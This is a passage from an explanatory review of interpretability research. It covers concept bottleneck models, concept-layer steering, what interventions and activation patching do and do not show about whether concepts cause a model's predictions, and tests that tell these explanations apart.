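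After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly Madsen and colleagues added the concepts' directions. They attribute this to the model never having been trained with added directions. In four short phases of the further training, they therefore added a concept's direction at tokens tagged with that concept, and the model learned to activate the concept and favour words typical of it.

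A shorter experiment isolated the effect of this practice. Further training without it raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208. Adding the practice raised the concept score to 1.244 and quality from 0.989 to 1.139, and barely changed the model's performance on general benchmarks. Practice therefore mainly helped the model write well while being steered.

The combined scores also somewhat overstate the model's performance, because each is the harmonic mean of scores already averaged across texts. If one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another the reverse, both averages are 1 and so is the combined score, although neither text is good. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, the final model scored 0.963 instead of 1.148.

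### Comparing the two routes

None of these studies compares a difference-in-means vector with a concept layer on the same model and task. Sun and colleagues report no steering score for ordinary Llama 3, although they could have prompted it or added a vector. Madsen and colleagues compare steering to both prompting and no steering. They argue that their directions should work better because the model learns and uses them itself, whereas other methods estimate a direction afterwards. This is plausible, but their benchmark doesn't test it.

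The published scores can't settle the question either. Steerling's much higher score of 1.148 isn't directly comparable with the 0.322 for difference in means in AxBench, which also scores whether the reply follows an instruction and uses different models and concepts. Only prompting appears in both benchmarks. It beat difference in means by a wide margin in AxBench, and in Steerling's tests, prompting the pretrained model scored slightly higher than steering even the final model.

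One can compute a steering vector for any model whose activations are accessible, but a concept layer has to be trained into the model. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven general benchmarks, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 per cent for six models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in scores the concept layer caused.

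Researchers could use Steerling-8B to test directly whether learned concept vectors steer better than difference-in-means vectors. Its training texts already have concept labels, so they could compute a difference-in-means vector for each of the 72 concepts and add it at the same layers as the learned one. They would need to tune the strength of both vectors on prompts not used in the test and score the resulting texts with the same judge. If the learned vectors did no better, the concept layer would have to be justified by its other uses, such as tracing which concepts contributed to an output.

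## What interventions show about whether concepts cause predictions

Suppose a radiologist changes a model's bone spur value from 1 to 0, and the prediction changes from "severe" to "not severe". She might conclude that bone spurs cause the prediction, but that could mean three different things:

- The use claim is that the number labelled "bone spur" affects the model's output.
- The meaning claim is that this number really stands for bone spurs. The encoder must compute it from evidence of spurs, and the label predictor f must treat it as information about spurs.
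- The world claim is that bone spurs in a patient's knee affect the true label.

Koh and colleagues limit their conclusions to how changing a predicted concept value would change the model's prediction. They don't address how changes in the knee itself would affect the patient's arthritis.

### Corrections can help even if the concept causes nothing

Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference with swelling. Swelling often accompanies arthritis, but causing a knee to swell wouldn't give the patient arthritis. A model can still use swelling to predict arthritis, and correcting a wrong swelling value can make its prediction more accurate.

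Suppose half of all patients have arthritis, and 80 per cent of them have a swollen knee, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The encoder can't detect swelling, so it outputs 0.5 for every knee, and f gives every patient a 50 per cent probability of arthritis. Once a doctor enters the true values, the probability becomes 80 per cent for patients with a swollen knee and 20 per cent for the rest. The model's answer is now right for 80 per cent of patients, up from 50.

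If the doctor then treats the swelling and enters the new value, the predicted probability of arthritis falls from 80 to 20 per cent, but a patient who had arthritis still has it. The improvement in accuracy shows that swelling predicts arthritis. Showing whether it causes arthritis would require evidence from outside the model, such as a trial that changes the swelling and follows the patients.

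The world claim also depends on what the label measures. In the knee data, radiologists use signs such as spurs to assign the grade. Removing a spur could therefore lower the grade without affecting the disease that caused the spur.

### What a changed output shows in a CBM

In a CBM without a residual channel, the use claim is true by construction for every concept value that f responds to. If f is linear, the concept's weight determines how much a given change to the concept value changes f's output, so running the intervention only confirms what can already be calculated.

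The effect of overwriting a unit is little evidence that the unit represents the concept it is named after. If someone swapped the names "bone spur" and "narrowing" on two units of a trained model, overwriting either unit would have the same effect as before, even though both names would now be wrong.

An improvement after true corrections is better evidence, because it suggests that f responds appropriately to the true concept values. But it tests only f, because a correction replaces the encoder's output and so can't show how the encoder produced it. Suppose the encoder predicts a spur whenever the X-ray comes from a particular machine. Correcting its values could improve f's predictions considerably, even though the encoder doesn't detect spurs.

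Researchers usually check the encoder by measuring concept accuracy, but Koh and colleagues warn that a model relying on a misleading correlation can score well if the validation data contain the same correlation. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) studied CBMs whose concept labels came from models trained on images and text. These CBMs often predicted the right task label from poor concepts, and concept accuracy wasn't strongly related to other measures of concept quality.

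Changing the image tests the encoder more directly. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, revised 2026) masked the parts of a bird photograph that showed certain concepts. The logits for several of those concepts rose when they should have fallen, yet the CBM still predicted the right species. That result comes from only one photograph, but they also masked the backgrounds of CUB photographs, which lowered the CBM's concept accuracy from 90.8 to 85.3 per cent and its task accuracy from 65.3 to 36.0 per cent. Some of that drop may have occurred because masked photographs look unlike the training images, so it doesn't measure exactly how much the model relied on backgrounds.

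A unit that tracks its concept accurately may still carry leaked information. Almudévar and colleagues point out that intervening on such a unit may change the output by overwriting the leaked information rather than by giving the model a new value for the spur.

### When the output ignores a correction

An unchanged output can also be misleading. Suppose a model predicts severe arthritis if a knee has either a spur or a narrowed joint space. If a knee has both, setting the spur value to 0 doesn't change the prediction, because narrowing alone is enough. The model does use the spur value, but only tests on knees without narrowing would show this.

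A residual channel creates a different problem. Take this label predictor:

score = 0.1 × spur + 3 × r − 1.5

The residual activation r is 1 when the X-ray shows a spur and 0 otherwise. For a knee with a spur, the score is 1.6 and the probability of severe arthritis is 0.83. Setting the spur value to 0 lowers the probability only to 0.82. But for an otherwise identical X-ray with no spur, both the spur value and r would be 0, and the probability would be 0.18.

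The intervention shows that the spur value has little effect while r stays the same. The spurs themselves may still have a large effect on the prediction, because the model gets nearly all its information about them through r.

### Edits that activate an unused pathway

In an ordinary network, researchers have to test whether the network uses a concept such as spurs, because a probe may detect it from activations that the rest of the network ignores. Even if an edit changes the output, it may not show how the network normally works, because the edit may have activated a pathway that real inputs leave inactive.

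Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units (x, 0, x), and outputs

0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

The output is therefore always x. It depends on the input only through unit 3, because unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

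Activation patching copies some of the activations from one input into the network's run on another. The table shows what happens when the network runs on x = 1 with activations copied from x = 5.

| Part copied | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction midway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

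The intervention in the last row looks as successful as copying unit 3. Along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the two inputs differ by 4/√2. Copying that difference adds 2 to both unit 1 and unit 2. The change in unit 1 doesn't affect the output, but unit 2 takes a value that no real input gives it, which adds 4 to the output. Copying both units in full has no effect, because unit 2 then keeps its usual value of 0.

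Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They copied activations between sentences that mentioned the two names in opposite orders, aiming to make the model prefer the wrong name.

They trained one direction in a layer that earlier research had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They split each direction into a connected part, which later computation can use, and a disconnected part, which it can't. For the residual stream, they based this split on the three attention heads that contribute most to this task. The table shows the average share of the logit gap between the right and wrong names that each copy removed.

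| Part copied | Unimportant layer (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8 | 123.6 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0 | 13.9 |

In the unimportant layer, the learned direction removed almost half of the gap, although copying the whole layer slightly widened it. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect, even though that part had no effect by itself. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect after the same kind of removal, as one would expect if the model really used that direction.

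Such directions are easy to find because at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. An effective direction therefore doesn't show that the layer has learned anything about the order of the names.

### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, but also consider another explanation. The layer might contain two real signals about name order that normally cancel out, and the edit might change only one of them. They think this is unlikely because, by their argument, such directions should exist in every layer of this kind that lies between two parts of a model where one passes information about a concept to the other. It would be surprising if all those layers contained pairs of signals that cancelled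 exactly.

They also concede that the distinction depends on how one divides up the network. Rotating the axes of the tiny network's hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They reply that the parts of a real language model have different functions, so its layers are natural units of explanation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

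In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine the role of training more closely. They start from the fact that a learned direction often has a larger effect than the full set of activations that contains it. Even the residual stream direction above removed 140.7 per cent of the gap, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole stream.

They show that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Let Δ be the difference between two inputs' activations, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to each activation. Copying the difference along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by about

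(w · d) × (d · Δ)

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying everything changes the output by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and copying only the perpendicular component changes it by −0.207. Selecting for larger effects therefore favors the halfway direction, even though Δ is the exact difference between the inputs.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 language models with a common method that trains a direction to produce the desired output. At the last state before the output, changing the trained direction had a larger effect than changing the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of changing the entire input. When they changed only the training loss, to match the actual effect instead of rewarding a larger one, the median result was within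 3 per cent of the target.

This supports the reply's point that training can produce misleading results. But Tanyel and Ayvaz also found the pattern that Makelov and colleagues had described. Across six smaller models, a trained direction changed the output at 4,300 locations where copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. The median change was only 4 per cent of the effect of changing the entire input. These results show that an edit can succeed at those locations, but not that the network itself uses them.

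Laguna and colleagues edit activations using linear probes trained to predict concepts, so the training doesn't reward large changes in the output. The edits can still have unrealistic effects if they move the activations too far.

### Tests that separate these explanations

A careful study can combine several tests. The table gives the expected results if the model uses the concept and if it doesn't.

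| Test | Concept used | Concept not used |
|---|---|---|
| Write in true values | Loss falls, mostly where the model's values were wrong | No consistent improvement |
| Write in false values | Loss rises as the output moves towards the answer that the false value suggests | Little change, or the same change as with true values |
| Change an irrelevant concept | Much smaller effect than changing the concept of interest | Similar effect |
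| Move the activations equally far in random directions | Much smaller effect | Similar effect |
| Compare inputs that really differ in the concept | Output changes in the same direction as after the edit | Output stays the same, even if the edit changes it |

False values are a useful control because almost any change can fix some wrong answers. In Narain and colleagues' intensive-care study, uninformative averages fixed some.

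True and false corrections aren't directly comparable, however, because they can differ in size. If the encoder gives a real spur a value of 0.9, the true correction raises it by 0.1 and the false one lowers it by 0.9. A large drop in accuracy after false corrections and a small gain after true ones may mean only that the encoder was already accurate.

Debole and colleagues use irrelevant concepts to test the meaning claim. They rank concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, from weakest to strongest. They train one simple classifier on the true values of the weakest concepts and another on the model's predictions for the same concepts. If the first classifier scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.7, the predictions must contain information about the label that the true values lack. They repeat this comparison as they add more concepts, and average the differences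 between the two scores.

Random directions are a weak control in large networks. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the direction that matters most to the output, so almost any direction related to the task will affect the output more. A stricter control for a trained direction is to randomise the layer's weights and train a second direction in the same way, as Makelov and colleagues did. If the second direction works equally well, the first one's success doesn't show that the original layer had learned the concept.

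Comparing real inputs shows how the model responds when the concept itself changes. The average difference between the model's outputs for inputs with and without the concept, with everything else the same, is its causal concept effect:

average of [output with the concept − output without it]

The inputs have to come in pairs that differ only in the concept. Knees with spurs often have narrowing as well, so comparing all X-rays that show spurs with all those that don't would not isolate the effect of spurs.

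Such pairs are easier to make for text than for X-rays, because a person can rewrite one part of a review and leave the rest alone. *CEBaB* (2022) provides restaurant reviews along with versions that people have edited to change one aspect, such as the food or the service. Suppose a model predicts 4.2 stars for a review that praises the food and 2.9 for a version that criticises it. The effect of the food on this prediction is 1.3 stars. If changing the model's internal "food" value moves the rating by only 0.1, most of that effect must not depend on this value. If it moves the rating by 3 stars, the intervention overstates the effect of changing the text.

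The causal concept effect includes a concept's influence through every route in the model, so it can't show which activations carry the concept. It also measures how the model responds to a review, not whether better food would make real customers give higher ratings.

### True and false corrections in three architectures

Huang and colleagues compared true and false corrections in a plain CBM, a concept embedding model and a CBM with an extra training term. The extra term organises the encoder's filters, which detect visual patterns, into groups that respond similarly.

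They wanted to know whether models with better organised filters respond more strongly to corrections. Their integrity score combines two measures. Group coherence is high when the filters in each group respond mainly to the same concept. Concept coverage is high when most of the filters relevant to a concept belong to one group. The score is the square root of the product of the two, so a low value for either reduces it.

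| Model | CUB | AwA2 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.500 | 0.406 | 0.341 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.362 | 0.353 | 0.367 |
| CBM with grouped filters | 0.617 | 0.439 | 0.403 |

On CUB, replacing predicted concepts with true values improved the grouped CBM's task accuracy almost as much as the plain CBM's. The concept embedding model gained less. When the researchers made every concept value false, the grouped CBM lost more accuracy than the concept embedding model did. They report similar patterns on AwA2 and CelebA.

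Huang and colleagues conclude that a higher integrity score is associated with a stronger response in both directions. But they also report that the plain CBM gained at least as much from true corrections as the grouped CBM, even though its integrity score was lower on all three datasets. On CelebA, the plain CBM had the lowest score of the three. The results come from one training run per model, so small differences may be due to chance.

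They argue that the grouped CBM responds more strongly because less information bypasses the concepts, not because its concept layer can hold more information. False values also caused a larger drop, which they wouldn't expect if as much information still bypassed the concepts.

The architectures alone could explain the contrast between the concept embedding model and the grouped CBM more simply. After a full correction, only the embedding model still receives information from the image, which can protect its predictions from false concept values but also limit the benefit of true ones.

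Huang and colleagues describe their result as responsiveness and say it isn't a direct causal measurement of leakage. They also call their evidence associative, because it doesn't show that better organised filters caused the stronger response.

### One model under four tests

This invented example shows how to combine the tests. A hospital has an ordinary network that predicts arthritis grades from 0 to 3, and a linear probe that detects spurs from the network's hidden activations. Researchers collect 200 pairs of X-rays. In each pair, only one knee has a spur, and all other recorded signs are the same. The network's average error on these X-rays is 0.50.

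| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Set the spur to its true value in every X-ray | Average error falls to 0.44 |
| Add a false spur to the knees without one | Predicted grade rises by 0.30, and their average error rises |
| Make an equally large edit for "left knee", an irrelevant concept | Predicted grade changes by 0.02 |
| Compare the real knees with and without a spur | Predicted grade is 0.10 higher with a spur |

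The first three results show that moving the activations along the spur direction affects the grade, that it does so much more than an irrelevant edit, and that true values improve the predictions. The last result shows that the network also responds to real differences between the knees.

At most, the tests show that this network gives higher grades to knees with spurs when the other recorded signs are the same, and that editing the spur direction moves its predictions the same way. The difference in grades between the real knees might still come from something unrecorded that accompanies spurs. The tests also can't show whether removing a spur would help a patient.

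They also don't show that the network normally uses the spur direction to produce the difference of 0.10. The false spur had three times that effect, possibly because the researchers set the probe's output too high. They can check this by giving each spur-free knee its partner's probe output instead of a fixed value for "present".

If the predicted grade then rises by about 0.10, the original edit was probably too large. If it still rises by about 0.30, either the other differences between the paired knees' activations must offset most of that effect, or the edit must activate a pathway that real spurs leave inactive. In either case, the researchers shouldn't report 0.30 as the effect of a spur on the network's prediction.
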